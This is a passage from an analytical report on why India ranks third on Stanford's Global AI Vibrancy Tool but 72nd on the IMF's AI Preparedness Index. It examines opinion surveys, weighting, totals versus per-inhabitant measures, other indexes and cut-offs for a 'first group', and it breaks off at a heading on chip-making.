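### The objection to opinion surveys

The IMF warns that several of its measures reflect "individuals' subjective assessments and experiences". Indian officials have long complained about international indexes of this kind. Their fullest case, *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022), predates the AIPI and examines three ratings of democracy and freedom. Sanyal and Arora both worked for the council that advises the prime minister on economics, though the paper gives their own views and not the government's.

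The ratings were Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index*, and the indexes of V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. All three feed into the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the IMF uses for its dimension on regulation and ethics. An expert's opinion of Indian elections can therefore affect India's AI preparedness score through two other indexes. Sanyal and Arora focused on a different effect. They estimated that the governance indicators account for 18 to 20% of a country's credit rating, which influences how much its government pays to borrow.

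Their main complaint is that small numbers of experts, usually unnamed, answer vague questions. They argue that no one can answer "How pervasive is corruption?" objectively for one country, let alone in a way that allows comparison with others. They also find some of the results absurd. Freedom House has called India only partly free in three periods: the Emergency of the mid-1970s, when the government suspended elections and jailed its opponents; the years of economic liberalisation from 1991 to 1996; and the present. V-Dem ranked India 93rd for liberal democracy, while Lesotho, which had a military coup in 2014, came 60th. India and the United States both get zero on one of V-Dem's component measures, the use of referendums.

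Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's director, replied in an interview with Sharma (2023), *India's Demotion To Electoral Autocracy Is Fair*, that 30 to 40 experts had assessed India over the previous ten years, with at least five for each subject. He said most experts come from the country they assess. V-Dem chooses scholars who have published on the subject and makes its recruitment rules public. It conceals the scholars' names because some governments might punish them. About half of its 450 indicators cover plain facts, such as the provisions of the electoral law.

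Lindberg also described how V-Dem deals with strict and lenient experts. Two people with the same information may give a country different marks because one of them demands more evidence before moving from 0 to 1. V-Dem's statistical model compares each expert's marks with those of others, across countries and years, and adjusts for the difference. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners also vary in strictness. Lindberg said the coup in Lesotho was short-lived and free elections followed in 2015. A democracy score describes a country's present condition, regardless of how long it has lasted.

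I think this answers the charge of secrecy well, at least for V-Dem. Lindberg could not answer for the other two organisations, which use different methods. His statistical adjustment also works best against the quirks of individual experts. If nearly all the specialists on a country shared the same mistaken impression, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. And Sanyal and Arora are surely right that a measure of referendums is of little use for judging democracy in a country of India's size. Business Standard's *No method in the madness* argued that the government should not dismiss reports merely because they are unfavourable, and that the rating bodies should not dismiss criticism because it comes from people close to the government.

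The dispute affects India's AIPI score less than either side might expect, because voice and accountability makes up at most a twelfth of it. If India had received zero for voice and accountability entirely because of biased experts, and the IMF replaced that zero with full marks, India's total would rise from 0.49 to about 0.58, still below China's. Any bias must have had a much smaller effect than this, since India's actual mark is unlikely to be zero and the three ratings are only some of the World Bank's sources.

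Leaving out the regulation and ethics dimension, which is based entirely on perceptions, would not help India either, because that dimension is India's best. India averages about 0.45 on the other three, compared with 0.65 for China and 0.72 for the United States. It would be further behind China and not meaningfully closer to the United States.

The opinions of business people deserve more scrutiny here. The World Economic Forum's surveys supply six of the 29 lines, including graduates' skills, the link between pay and productivity, and the law's adaptability to digital business. The surveys ask executives about the countries where they work, and an executive in Mumbai may have a different idea of adaptable law from one in Copenhagen. Sanyal and Arora's argument about vague questions applies to these surveys as well as to the democracy ratings, and Lindberg's reply doesn't cover them.

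### Is India ahead of what its economy would predict?

Mandon used the index to ask which countries are better prepared than one would expect. He began with economic complexity, a measure of how much knowledge an economy contains. Countries score high if they export many kinds of products, especially sophisticated ones. He combined this with a similar measure for published research. Across 125 countries, complexity accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in AIPI scores, which suggests that the index largely reflects general economic development.

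He then fitted a straight line to the scores, giving populous countries more weight:

predicted AIPI = α + β × complexity

α and β are the values that best fit the line to the data. A country above the line is better prepared than expected for its economy. To count as an "overperformer", it must also have an AIPI score above a minimum for its income group. This excludes very badly prepared countries that would otherwise qualify only because their economies are even weaker than their scores.

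India qualifies in the group of low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where the minimum score is 0.4, together with Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam. Mandon also compared all middle-income countries, with a minimum of 0.5, and the seven that passed were Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Ukraine. India's 0.492 falls just short. Since he rounded the minimums to one decimal place, I wouldn't make much of so narrow a miss, but whether India qualifies does depend on including the poorest countries in the comparison.

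An "overperformer" is a country that scores higher than expected for the complexity of its economy, not necessarily a leader. Ghana and Rwanda are overperformers, but the United States isn't, because its score of 0.77 is about what is expected for such a complex economy. India's place on the list reflects good progress relative to its means, though it ranks 72nd overall.

Part of India's good result may come from the trade data. Mandon's export figures use a customs classification that covers goods but not services. India sells software and other IT services worldwide, so its economy is probably more complex than the figures suggest. A higher complexity figure would raise India's predicted score and reduce the margin by which it beats that prediction.

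The study's explanation of why countries overperform is less convincing. In the group of seven countries that includes India, regulation and ethics contributes 30.1% of the combined score, more than any other dimension, and Mandon takes this as a sign that institutions are important. But he weighted the countries by population, and more than four fifths of the group's people live in India. India's own share for regulation, based on the scores above, is about 31%. Because the group's figure mostly reflects India, it is weak evidence of a pattern among poorer countries.

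He connects India's strength in regulation with official plans for responsible AI, such as a 2018 strategy that called for ethics councils in research centres. The AIPI doesn't record whether a country has such a plan, so the strategy could affect India's regulation score only by changing people's opinions of its laws and government. In his account of skills, he cites a training programme with more than 1.8 million learners. The index doesn't count AI courses, though its measure of digital skills may reflect their results.

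Mandon's later article, the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, goes further and treats scores above the line as "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". But the distance from the line reflects everything that complexity leaves out, including history, language and errors in the data. His own study found that life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 are all associated with a high AIPI score today, and current governments did not choose those conditions. He is more convincing when he recommends that governments learn from countries that do better with similar means. For India, that would mean looking at Indonesia or Vietnam before Singapore.

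The World Bank described India more favourably on 6 October 2026, when its acting country director, Paul Procee, called the country "one of the top 10 leading emerging-market performers on AI readiness", according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). The article doesn't name the measure he used, but it is almost certainly not the AIPI. 71 economies rank above India on that index, and only about forty economies are advanced, so about thirty emerging ones must score higher than India. The World Bank may have used a different index or a narrower list of emerging markets. In its report, it also called for better infrastructure, wider access to AI and a more capable workforce. Digital infrastructure is one of the two dimensions on which India scores lowest in the AIPI.

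## What does Stanford measure, and does it place India third?

Stanford ranks India third of 36 countries, behind the United States and China, using data for 2024. The ranking measures how much AI activity each country has. At Davos, Vaishnaw presented it as a ranking of AI penetration, preparedness and talent. Only his claim about talent is close to a Stanford result.

The ranking comes from the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The same team writes the AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field. The 2024 paper *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. It argues that older comparisons often rely on general measures, such as internet use and the number of science graduates, which may not show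 what a country is doing in AI. The IMF's index includes both measures.

### From indicators to a score

The 2024 edition of the tool had 42 indicators in eight groups, which Stanford calls pillars.

| Pillar | Weight in the 2024 edition | Typical indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, notable models, shared code |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, newly funded companies, hiring, skills |
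| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, internet speed, exports of semiconductor parts |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | A national AI strategy, AI laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Papers on the subject submitted to six conferences |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree courses taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Number and tone of social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers |

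Stanford rescales each indicator from 0 to 100 across the 36 countries, using the min-max formula. It takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillars. A country with no figure for an indicator gets the median of the other countries. India had figures for 86% of the indicators in 2023, so up to six of its scores were medians rather than Indian data.

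Four senior members of the AI Index team each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and Stanford uses the median of their choices. The weights depend on the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. The team thought education relatively important, for example, but gave it a low weight because the data covered some countries much better than others.

Multiplied together, Stanford's weights give a country 4.4 points out of 100 for having a national AI strategy, whatever it contains, but only 3.7 for producing more notable models than any other country. India published a strategy in 2018, which would account for about a sixth of its score for 2023. The strategy points probably have little effect on the ranking, since so many countries have strategies, but they make the total scores harder to interpret.

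Most countries' totals also look low because the United States is so far ahead on some measures. Private investors put $67.2 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2023 and $7.8 billion into those in China, so the United States scores 100 on that indicator and China, in second place, scores about 12. India's latest total of 21.59 puts it, on a weighted average of the indicators, about a fifth of the way from the lowest country to the highest.

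Visitors to the website can change any weight with a slider, or switch from national totals to per-person figures. Newspapers report the ranking based on Stanford's own weights and national totals. If every pillar except talent were given zero weight, India would rank at or near the top.

### Forty-two indicators or 23?

Reports differ on what the 2025 edition measures. Outlook Business's *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives 42 indicators in eight areas, while Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), a story from the news agency PTI, lists seven pillars.

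The larger numbers almost certainly describe the old edition. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "streamlined indicator set". The trade website AI Spectrum India reports that Stanford cut its scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar, which would turn eight pillars into seven. The site gets the years of the data wrong, so its figure of 23 is less certain than the seven pillars. The confusion probably started with Stanford HAI's landing page, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, which still gave the old numbers in June 2026, about seven months after the new edition came out.

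### India's rise to third

| Country | 2024 edition (2023 data) | 2025 edition (2024 data) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 (1st) | 78.60 (1st) |
| China | 40.17 (2nd) | 36.95 (2nd) |
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 21.59 (3rd) |
| South Korea | 20.48 (7th) | 17.24 (4th) |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 (3rd) | 16.64 (5th) |

India scores 57 points below the United States and 15 below China, but more than 4 above South Korea. Fattorini and colleagues warned in 2024 that gaps below the top few places are small, and that slight changes to the weights can reverse them. India's lead over South Korea is harder to reverse. If a pillar makes up a fifth of the total, India's score on it would have to fall by about 22 points before South Korea caught up. Third place could still be temporary, since one unusual figure can distort a single year's ranking, so the team planned to add averages over three or five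 years.

As first published, Stanford's rankings show India rising one place, from fourth for 2023 in the 2024 edition to third the following year. The Indian press emphasized a climb from seventh to third, which uses a revised rank for 2023. Stanford must have calculated that rank with its new method and perhaps with corrected data. The revision also moved Britain from third to sixth.

The new method therefore doesn't explain the climb in any simple way. AI Spectrum India suggests that the new talent pillar suits India, but the revision as a whole lowered India's rank for 2023. The revision may still have made the climb steeper. With fewer indicators, each counts for more on average, so a good year on one or two moves the total further.

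Daily Excelsior reported that India improved on research and development, responsible AI, the economy and talent. Research probably contributed most to India's rise, because it had the largest weight in the 2024 edition. An IANS story in The Free Press Journal (2026) also credits research with lifting India past Japan, Germany, Singapore and Britain. India was already strong in this area. For 2023, Stanford ranked it first for citations of AI conference papers and third for the number of journal papers.

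India also came second for AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The figure usually quoted for 2024 is 19.9% of the world's AI projects. A project can be anything from a student's exercise to software that thousands of companies depend on, so this share shows that many people in India write AI code, but not how good the code is. The tool also counts stars, which users give to projects that interest them, and The Free Press Journal reports that India came second on those as well. Stars are better evidence of quality than the number of projects, though a popular project isn't necessarily a good one.

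India fell five places on policy and governance. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that India passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025, while the United States passed 25 and South Korea 17. The pillar counts laws without assessing their quality, so a country that regulates AI well under its existing laws would get no credit.

In the 2024 paper, Fattorini and colleagues on Stanford's team sorted the leading countries into tiers, with the United States and China at the top and Britain and India in a stable middle tier. Below them, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea often exchanged places. These tiers are close to the division Bremmer made at Davos, and they come from the institution that Vaishnaw cited against him. India has since overtaken Britain, but China is still well ahead of India.

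### The ranking per inhabitant

The order changes considerably when Stanford adjusts for population. For 2023, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The 2024 paper also names Finland, Ireland, Israel, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden as doing especially well on this basis. India, fourth on totals that year, is not among them.

India has many AI specialists, but few relative to its population. Zeki, a company that tracks AI researchers and inventors outside China, counted 50,460 in India in 2025, 220,520 in the United States and 48,520 in Germany, according to ThePrint. That is roughly 36 per million inhabitants in India, 650 in the United States and 580 in Germany. Dividing by population would also sharply lower India's scores on papers, patents, investment and code, but not on indicators that are already proportions, such as those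 for skills and hiring.

### "Third" in penetration

Vaishnaw's first claim was that Stanford ranked India third for AI penetration. Most listeners would take this to mean how widely people use AI, which the tool does not measure. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. A country's overall rank does not show how widely its people use AI either. The United States leads the vibrancy ranking by a wide margin, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it only 24th for the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of its population.

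The closest measure Stanford publishes is relative AI skill penetration, which compares how often workers in different countries list AI skills on LinkedIn. LinkedIn finds the 50 skills most characteristic of its members in a country, giving less weight to skills that nearly everyone lists, and calculates what share of them are AI skills. It then divides that share by the world average for similar occupations. If 5 of the 50 characteristic skills of Indian software engineers were AI skills, and the average for software engineers worldwide were 2, India's ratio for that occupation would be 2.5.

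India's overall ratio for 2015 to 2024 is usually given as 2.5, which put it second, just behind the United States. In the 2026 AI Index the ratio is 3.0 and India comes first, according to ThePrint. Both results are above third, so if Vaishnaw meant skills, he understated India's rank.

The ratio compares engineers with engineers and accountants with accountants, so a country with very few engineers could score as high as India. It therefore doesn't show that Indian workers in general are two and a half or three times as likely to have AI skills as workers elsewhere. LinkedIn's members are also a poor sample of India's workforce, in which hundreds of millions of people farm, build or trade without an online profile. Members choose which skills to list, and jobseekers have a reason to list fashionable ones. Stanford gave the measure only about 1% of the total score in 2024, partly because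 LinkedIn's figures were missing for about a third of the countries.

### "Third" in preparedness

The claim about preparedness matters most to the dispute because Vaishnaw used it to answer the IMF's index, but no Stanford ranking places India third for preparedness. He most likely meant the overall vibrancy ranking, where India is third. But Fattorini and colleagues contrast their vibrancy tool with the IMF's index, describing the IMF's as focused on adoption and their own as a broader record of AI activity.

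Parts of the tool are relevant to preparedness, since fast internet helps a country adopt AI and a national strategy may too. In the 2024 edition, however, infrastructure and policy together made up less than 29% of the score. The infrastructure pillar included exports of semiconductor parts, which have little to do with whether a hospital or a bank can use AI. Policy is also the pillar on which India has since done worse.

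Other people in India have made the same mistake. C4S Courses' *India Ranks 3rd in Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Index 2025*, a digest for people preparing for competitive exams, lists "national AI preparedness" among the things the tool measures. Vaishnaw's own ministry has been more careful. Digital India's *Encouraged by the Government’s initiatives, the private sector is increasingly investing*, on the ministry's website, accurately says India ranks third for "AI competitiveness and ecosystem vibrancy".

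### "Second" in talent

The talent claim was made before Davos. On 31 December, Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025) quoted Priyank Kharge, a minister in the Karnataka state government, as saying that India "already ranks No. 2 globally" for talent. In February, The Free Press Journal put India ahead of the United States on talent because of India's results for skill penetration and hiring. C4S Courses also reports that the United States leads on most pillars but not on talent. The reports leave it unclear whether India came first or second, but either rank would support Vaishnaw's claim.

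The talent measures count fast growth as well as size, which helps India. The Press Information Bureau cites Stanford's finding of "about 33%" annual growth in AI hiring, the highest of any country in 2024. To calculate this figure, LinkedIn divides the hiring rate for AI workers by the hiring rate for all workers, then measures how much that ratio has changed in a year. A rise from 1.00 to 1.33 would count as 33% growth, even if companies had hired fewer AI workers than the year before, as long as they had cut other hiring more.

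India's growth rate on this measure was 16.8% in 2023 and roughly doubled the next year. Brazil and Saudi Arabia came next in 2024, with 30.8% and 28.7%, and neither is a leading developer of AI. A country that already employs many AI specialists will find it harder to grow at that pace. In the 2024 edition, the top country for hiring growth earned 2.2 points of its total score from this indicator, half of India's current lead over South Korea.

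A second figure that Indian officials often cite also measures growth. AI talent concentration, the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills or jobs, rose by 252% in India between 2016 and 2024, to about three and a half times its 2016 level. This was the largest increase of any country, followed by Costa Rica (240%) and Portugal (237%).

Zeki's count of researchers and inventors measures size instead. India comes second, but the count leaves out China and India is only 4% ahead of Germany, so it gives Vaishnaw less independent support than the rank suggests. With China included, India would probably be third.

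The tool's data may overstate India's standing in a similar way. GitHub and LinkedIn are American websites that work largely in English, and the education indicators in the 2024 edition covered only courses taught in English. Many Indian engineers study and work in English, while most Chinese engineers don't. Stanford's team reduced the weight of education partly because of this problem. Comparing India with China on talent is therefore much less reliable than comparing it with Britain.

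### The movement of AI workers

A large pool of talent is worth less to a country if its members leave. In 2024, India lost 1.55 more AI workers than it gained for every 10,000 LinkedIn members. Most of those 10,000 members don't work in AI, so the loss is a larger share of India's AI workers than of its LinkedIn members. If 100 of them did, the net loss would be about 1.5% of India's AI workers in a single year.

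The 2026 AI Index puts India's net outflow of highly skilled workers at 16.9 for 2025, ThePrint reports. That is the largest of any country in the data and more than twice Canada's 7.1. The article gives no unit, so the figure can't be compared with the one for 2024 or taken as evidence that departures rose tenfold. India has many highly skilled workers, but its place at the top of this ranking is still bad news.

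The same report describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". This is hard to reconcile with the largest outflow in the table, unless the change has only just begun. The reason offered is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. ThePrint infers that Indian specialists are starting to stay at home because America has become harder to enter. Some may be staying, but others could go to Europe or the Gulf instead, and those who stay only because they can't get a visa may leave when the rules change.

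### The next edition

The Free Press Journal called its source the "2026 Global Vibrancy Index", but the story appeared in February, so it must refer to the November 2025 edition. Stanford HAI said in its 2026 report that it would update the tool by the end of the year.

The update could lower India's score even if Indian AI has grown. Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure. Investment in China also grew, to $12.4 billion, but on the min-max scale China's score for that indicator would fall from about 12 to about 4. The same effect would lower the scores of India and the countries just below it, so India could still rank third with a lower score.

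## Why is India third on one list and 72nd on another?

India's two ranks are far apart mainly because Stanford adds up each country's AI activity, while most of the IMF's measures describe the average inhabitant. India has about 1.4 billion people and a low average income, so it does well on totals and badly on averages. Differences in the lists' subject and length matter somewhat less. The age of the data, the weights and the IMF's use of opinion surveys explain very little.

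### Totals and amounts per inhabitant

The best evidence comes from an index calculated using both national totals and relative amounts. *State of India's Digital Economy, 2026* (Mishra, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), written for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a research institute in New Delhi, compares 71 countries. It gives each country a "scale" score based on national totals and an "intensity" score based on amounts per person, user, firm or unit of output, using nearly the same 58 measures for both. Among ten members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, India ranks second on scale, behind China, but fifth on intensity, behind the United Arab Emirates, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Some measures, such as download speeds, are identical in both scores, so the comparison probably understates how much the choice of method matters.

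Across all 71 countries, population accounts for about half of the variation in scale and almost none of the variation in intensity. Average income accounts for about 65% of the variation in intensity but is only weakly related to scale. The United States is both populous and rich, so it scores well on both measures. India is populous, but its output per person is about $2,700 a year, and few countries' rankings depend as much on the choice of measure.

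Two invented countries show how a pair can swap places in a ranking while the facts stay the same. Freedonia is poor and has a billion inhabitants, 300,000 AI specialists and 150 million broadband subscriptions. Sylvania is rich and has 10 million inhabitants, 20,000 specialists and 4 million subscriptions. For simplicity, suppose the lowest figure in the world is zero on every measure, so that min-max normalisation divides each figure by the highest. The world's highest totals are 600,000 specialists and 500 million subscriptions, and its highest rates are 4,000 specialists per million inhabitants and 50 subscriptions per 100.

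| Measure | Freedonia | Score | Sylvania | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 300,000 | 0.50 | 20,000 | 0.03 |
| Broadband subscriptions | 150 million | 0.30 | 4 million | 0.01 |
| Totals-based index | | 0.40 | | 0.02 |
| Specialists per million inhabitants | 300 | 0.08 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Subscriptions per 100 inhabitants | 15 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Per-inhabitant index | | 0.19 | | 0.65 |

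Freedonia leads on both totals and Sylvania leads on both per-inhabitant rates, so switching from totals to rates reverses their order whatever the weights. If Freedonia trains another 300,000 specialists, its totals-based index rises by 0.25 but its per-inhabitant index rises by less than 0.04, so a minister who had paid for the training would prefer to quote the totals-based index.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* argues that scale drives innovation in AI. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so a firm with a huge home market can spread the cost of research over more customers, and it collects more data from them. Widespread adoption depends instead on the connections, computing power, data and skills available per person. On this argument, Stanford is right to use totals for AI activity and the IMF is right to use averages for readiness to adopt.

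Mishra and colleagues object that the IMF measures the readiness of the average user and calls it the readiness of the country. They want the IMF to add scale to its index. That would make the index a better guide to a country's weight in the AI industry, but a worse guide for the governments the IMF advises. India would rise up the list because of its population, and its government would learn nothing about which services or laws to improve.

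### AI activity and general conditions

India does better on measures specific to AI, which dominate Stanford's tool, than on the general conditions that dominate the IMF's index. When Mishra and colleagues plotted countries' AI scores against their scores for the rest of the digital economy, India was well above the trend line. Both scores were averages of scale and intensity, so the method of counting can't explain the difference.

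Still, what an index measures probably matters less than whether it counts totals or amounts per inhabitant. India was fourth on Stanford's totals for 2023 but not among the leaders per inhabitant, although both rankings use AI measures. India would therefore still rank well below third if the IMF replaced the telephone lines in its index with AI measures but counted those per inhabitant. If the IMF instead kept the telephone lines and counted totals, India would be near the top.

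### Thirty-six countries or 174

Stanford ranks only 36 countries, so India could not have come 72nd on its list. It includes countries with figures for at least 70% of its indicators, averaged over three years, and makes exceptions for six that it considers strategically important, including Russia and Saudi Arabia. Most of the countries on the resulting list are rich. The IMF classes 25 of them as advanced economies, and India has the lowest average income of the 36.

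India ranks last or next to last among these 36 countries by AIPI score. Mishra and colleagues place it 71st on the IMF's full list, behind the other very populous emerging economies among the 36, China (30th) and Brazil (65th). The Indian government's portal places India 72nd. AIPI scores rise closely with economic development, and South Africa is the only country of the 36 besides India with a lower average income than Brazil, so it is the only one that could plausibly rank below India.

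Shortening the IMF's list therefore removes about half of the 69 places between India's two ranks, but it lowers India's relative position, from the upper half of the long list to the bottom of the short one. The remaining gap, from about 36th to third among the same countries, must come from what the two institutions measure and how.

Adding the 138 missing economies to Stanford's list would make little difference to India's rank. Few of them have anything like India's volume of AI research or its number of programmers. Taiwan is the most likely to overtake India, so India would probably still be third or fourth out of 174.

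### Data years, weights and surveys

Stanford's latest ranking uses data for 2024, while the IMF's index describes 2023, with some older figures. India has been improving quickly. Its number of internet users grew by 8.8% between 2023 and 2024, compared with an average of 2.1% in the other nine countries in ICRIER's top ten. But the measure of internet users has a weight of only 2.5% in the IMF's index. If India had gained ten users per 100 inhabitants since the IMF collected its data, its score would rise by about 0.0025, equivalent to less than one place in the ranking. If all ten measures of digital infrastructure had improved as much and no other country had improved, India's score would rise by 0.025, moving it up seven or eight places.

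Different weights wouldn't bring India level with the leading countries on the AIPI either, because it trails them on all four dimensions. The opinion surveys explain the least about its low rank, because India does best on the dimension based entirely on perceptions.

Stanford's ranking depends more on how its indicators are weighted. For the 2024 edition, Fattorini and colleagues also published three narrower indexes, each using some of the tool's indicators. India was third on innovation, which covers research and infrastructure. Luxembourg was third on economic competitiveness, and Belgium was third on policy and public engagement. India ranks high overall partly because the Stanford team thinks research deserves the most weight.

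### Other rankings

The same pattern appears across the other rankings that include India.

| Ranking | What it measures | India's place |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | AI activity, as national totals | 3rd of 36 |
| ICRIER, AI measures only | AI activity and capability, half on totals | 4th of 64 |
| ICRIER, all measures | The digital economy, half on totals | 5th of 71 |
| Tortoise's Global AI Index | AI investment, innovation and use, as totals and relative amounts | Top ten of 83 |
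| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | 27th of 195 |
| Network Readiness Index | Technology, people, governance and impact | About 45th of 127 |
| IMF's AI Preparedness Index | Conditions for adopting AI, mostly per inhabitant | 72nd of 174 |
| UN E-Government Development Index | Online public services, infrastructure and education | About 97th of 193 |
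| UN's ICT Development Index | Access to digital technology, its use and related skills | About 130th of 176 |

India ranks near the top on measures that are specific to AI and include national totals, and lowest on measures of ordinary people's access to digital technology.

The Government AI Readiness Index, the ranking in the middle of the table, combines two very different results for India. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compiled it for the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave India 66.55 out of 100 overall. India scores 96 for policy capacity, which covers a government's plans for AI and its commitment to them. Only four countries score higher, and the United States scores 92.5. India scores 54.85 for "development and diffusion", which covers the maturity of the AI sector, its skilled workers and the spread of the technology. That score puts it 25th, far behind the United States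 (88.16) and China (74.67).

India's place on this index has risen steeply, from about 46th in an earlier edition. Iida and colleagues attribute its "strong year-on-year progress" to measures such as new guidelines on AI governance and a five-year public investment of almost $1.3 billion. But they also broadened the index, from how ready a government was to use AI in public services to everything a government does to bring the benefits of AI to the public. China climbed from 23rd to 8th in the same year, even though its AI industry was already among the strongest in the world, so the new method probably explains part of both rises.

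India's component scores in Tortoise's index are just as uneven. As Mishra and colleagues reproduce them, India gets 41 for talent, compared with 100 for the United States and 25 for China, but 14 for commercial activity and 10 for research. The low research score is surprising because India does well on research in Stanford's index, and it suggests that even two indexes devoted to AI may disagree about the same component.

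ICRIER's ranking of India in fourth place adds little independent support to Stanford's ranking of it in third, because 13 of the 15 AI measures ICRIER used come from Stanford, Tortoise or Oxford Insights. Mishra and colleagues say that they have recombined existing indexes and are not offering entirely new evidence.

### Criticism of AI rankings, and their uses

Mishra and colleagues make the fullest case against the IMF's index. They argue that it neglects scale, contains little about AI and produces implausible results, since seven of the top ten countries are European while China is 30th. They also question whether an institution set up to oversee exchange rates has the expertise to build one. Their account of the Davos dispute is unreliable because they date the panel to February and repeat the mistaken report that the IMF had put India in a "second tier".

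Their complaint about relevance is fair. Puerta Pereira also lists the use of broad indicators instead of AI-specific ones as a weakness of both the IMF's index and Oxford Insights'. Their argument that the results are implausible is weaker. It relies on only two of the IMF's top ten countries also being in Stanford's top ten, but there is no reason to expect an index of readiness to match an index of activity. Denmark may well be better prepared than China to use AI in every clinic and school, and still produce far fewer models.

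Mishra and colleagues warn that most AI indicators, including many of their own, measure inputs such as papers, skills and funding, and that the same inputs could produce very different gains in output or exports. A country's position in any of these rankings can also change because the index has changed. India rose from eighth to fifth in the ICRIER ranking partly because the new edition covers 71 countries instead of 32. Scores are scaled between the lowest and highest values, so adding some countries with slower internet connections raised India's score for download speed. ICRIER also dropped measures of the gender gap and financial technology, on which India had done comparatively badly, because it lacked data.

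China is also hard to rank because its government publishes little about its AI projects and its firms work largely apart from Western platforms. Iida and colleagues therefore think that even 8th place understates China's strength. Rankings can contain plain mistakes too, and Oxford Insights had to replace the edition it published in December 2025 because some of the scores and ranks were wrong.

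A defender of AI indexes can argue that policymakers need some way to compare countries, and that without indexes, ministers would often choose whichever statistics flatter them. Puerta Pereira credits the indexes with informing policy, exposing gaps and making governments more accountable. Stanford publishes its data and lets anyone change the weights, so critics can test their objections.

This defence is strongest for the separate components. India's 27th place on the Oxford Insights index gives a minister little to act on, but its scores of 96 for policy and 55 for development and diffusion indicate that the government's plans are well ahead of the country's AI sector. The overall ranks are still useful where the gaps are large. The United States comes first on the Stanford, ICRIER and Oxford Insights rankings, although they measure different things in different ways, and no reasonable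 change to the weights would alter that.

### Where does the first group end?

A ranking puts countries in order but doesn't divide them into groups. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and the scores show how much depends on that choice. These are Stanford's, from the 2025 edition:

| Country | Score | Share of the US score | Share of China's score | Gap to the next country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.60 | 100% | 213% | 41.65 |
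| China | 36.95 | 47% | 100% | 15.36 |
| India | 21.59 | 27% | 58% | 4.35 |
| South Korea | 17.24 | 22% | 47% | 0.60 |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 | 21% | 45% | |

(India's 27% doesn't mean that it has 27% as much AI activity as the United States. Min-max scores measure the distance from the lowest country, so the gaps are easier to interpret than the shares.)

| Cut-off for the first group | Score needed | Members |
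|---|---|---|
| Half of the US score | 39.30 | United States |
| 40% of the US score | 31.44 | United States, China |
| A third of the US score | 26.20 | United States, China |
| A quarter of the US score | 19.65 | United States, China, India |
| Half of China's score | 18.48 | United States, China, India |
| A fifth of the US score | 15.72 | United States, China, India, South Korea, United Kingdom and perhaps others |

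India scores 21.59, so any cut-off up to that score puts it in the first group. South Korea is next, 4.35 points lower, and a first group of exactly three needs a cut-off between those two scores. The gap between China and India is more than three times as wide, so anyone who looks for natural breaks in the scores will put the line above India. The widest gap is between the United States and China, so a strict reader could leave China out too.

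India does much better under a cut-off by rank, such as the top three or top five, because rank ignores how far each country trails the leader. India can even rise in rank while falling further behind the leader. In Stanford's 2023 data, as first published, India ranked fourth with 36% of the US score, so a cut-off at a third of the US score would have included both India and Britain. In the next edition, India rose to third but fell to 27% of the US score, so the same cut-off excludes it. Stanford changed its method between the two editions, so India may not really have lost ground.

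ICRIER's scores are more favourable to India. On AI alone, the United States scores 89.5, China 48.6, Singapore 38.6, India 37.1 and the next country 33.0. A cut-off at 40% of the US score leaves only two countries on Stanford's figures, but on ICRIER's it includes both Singapore and India. Even so, the gap below China is again much wider than the gap below India.

The people who compile these rankings tend to leave India out of the top group when they sort countries. Iida and colleagues describe leadership in AI as "increasingly bipolar", with the United States and China as the two dominant forces, although the heading above that passage calls the landscape multipolar. Mishra and colleagues rank India fifth in the digital economy as a whole, but they reserve the description "true digital leaders" for countries that combine scale with intensity, including the United States and China. They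 put India with Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam among the countries that have scale but lack intensity.

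## How far has India got with chips, data centres and energy?

India is working on all three, and its data centres have grown quickly, but it doesn't lead in any. In late 2026 its chip plants were packaging chips, and its first large silicon factory was not due to open until 2028. Its data centres had four times their 2020 capacity, though this was still small by American standards. They used a small share of the country's electricity, but power and water could limit their growth in some cities.

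### How a chip is made

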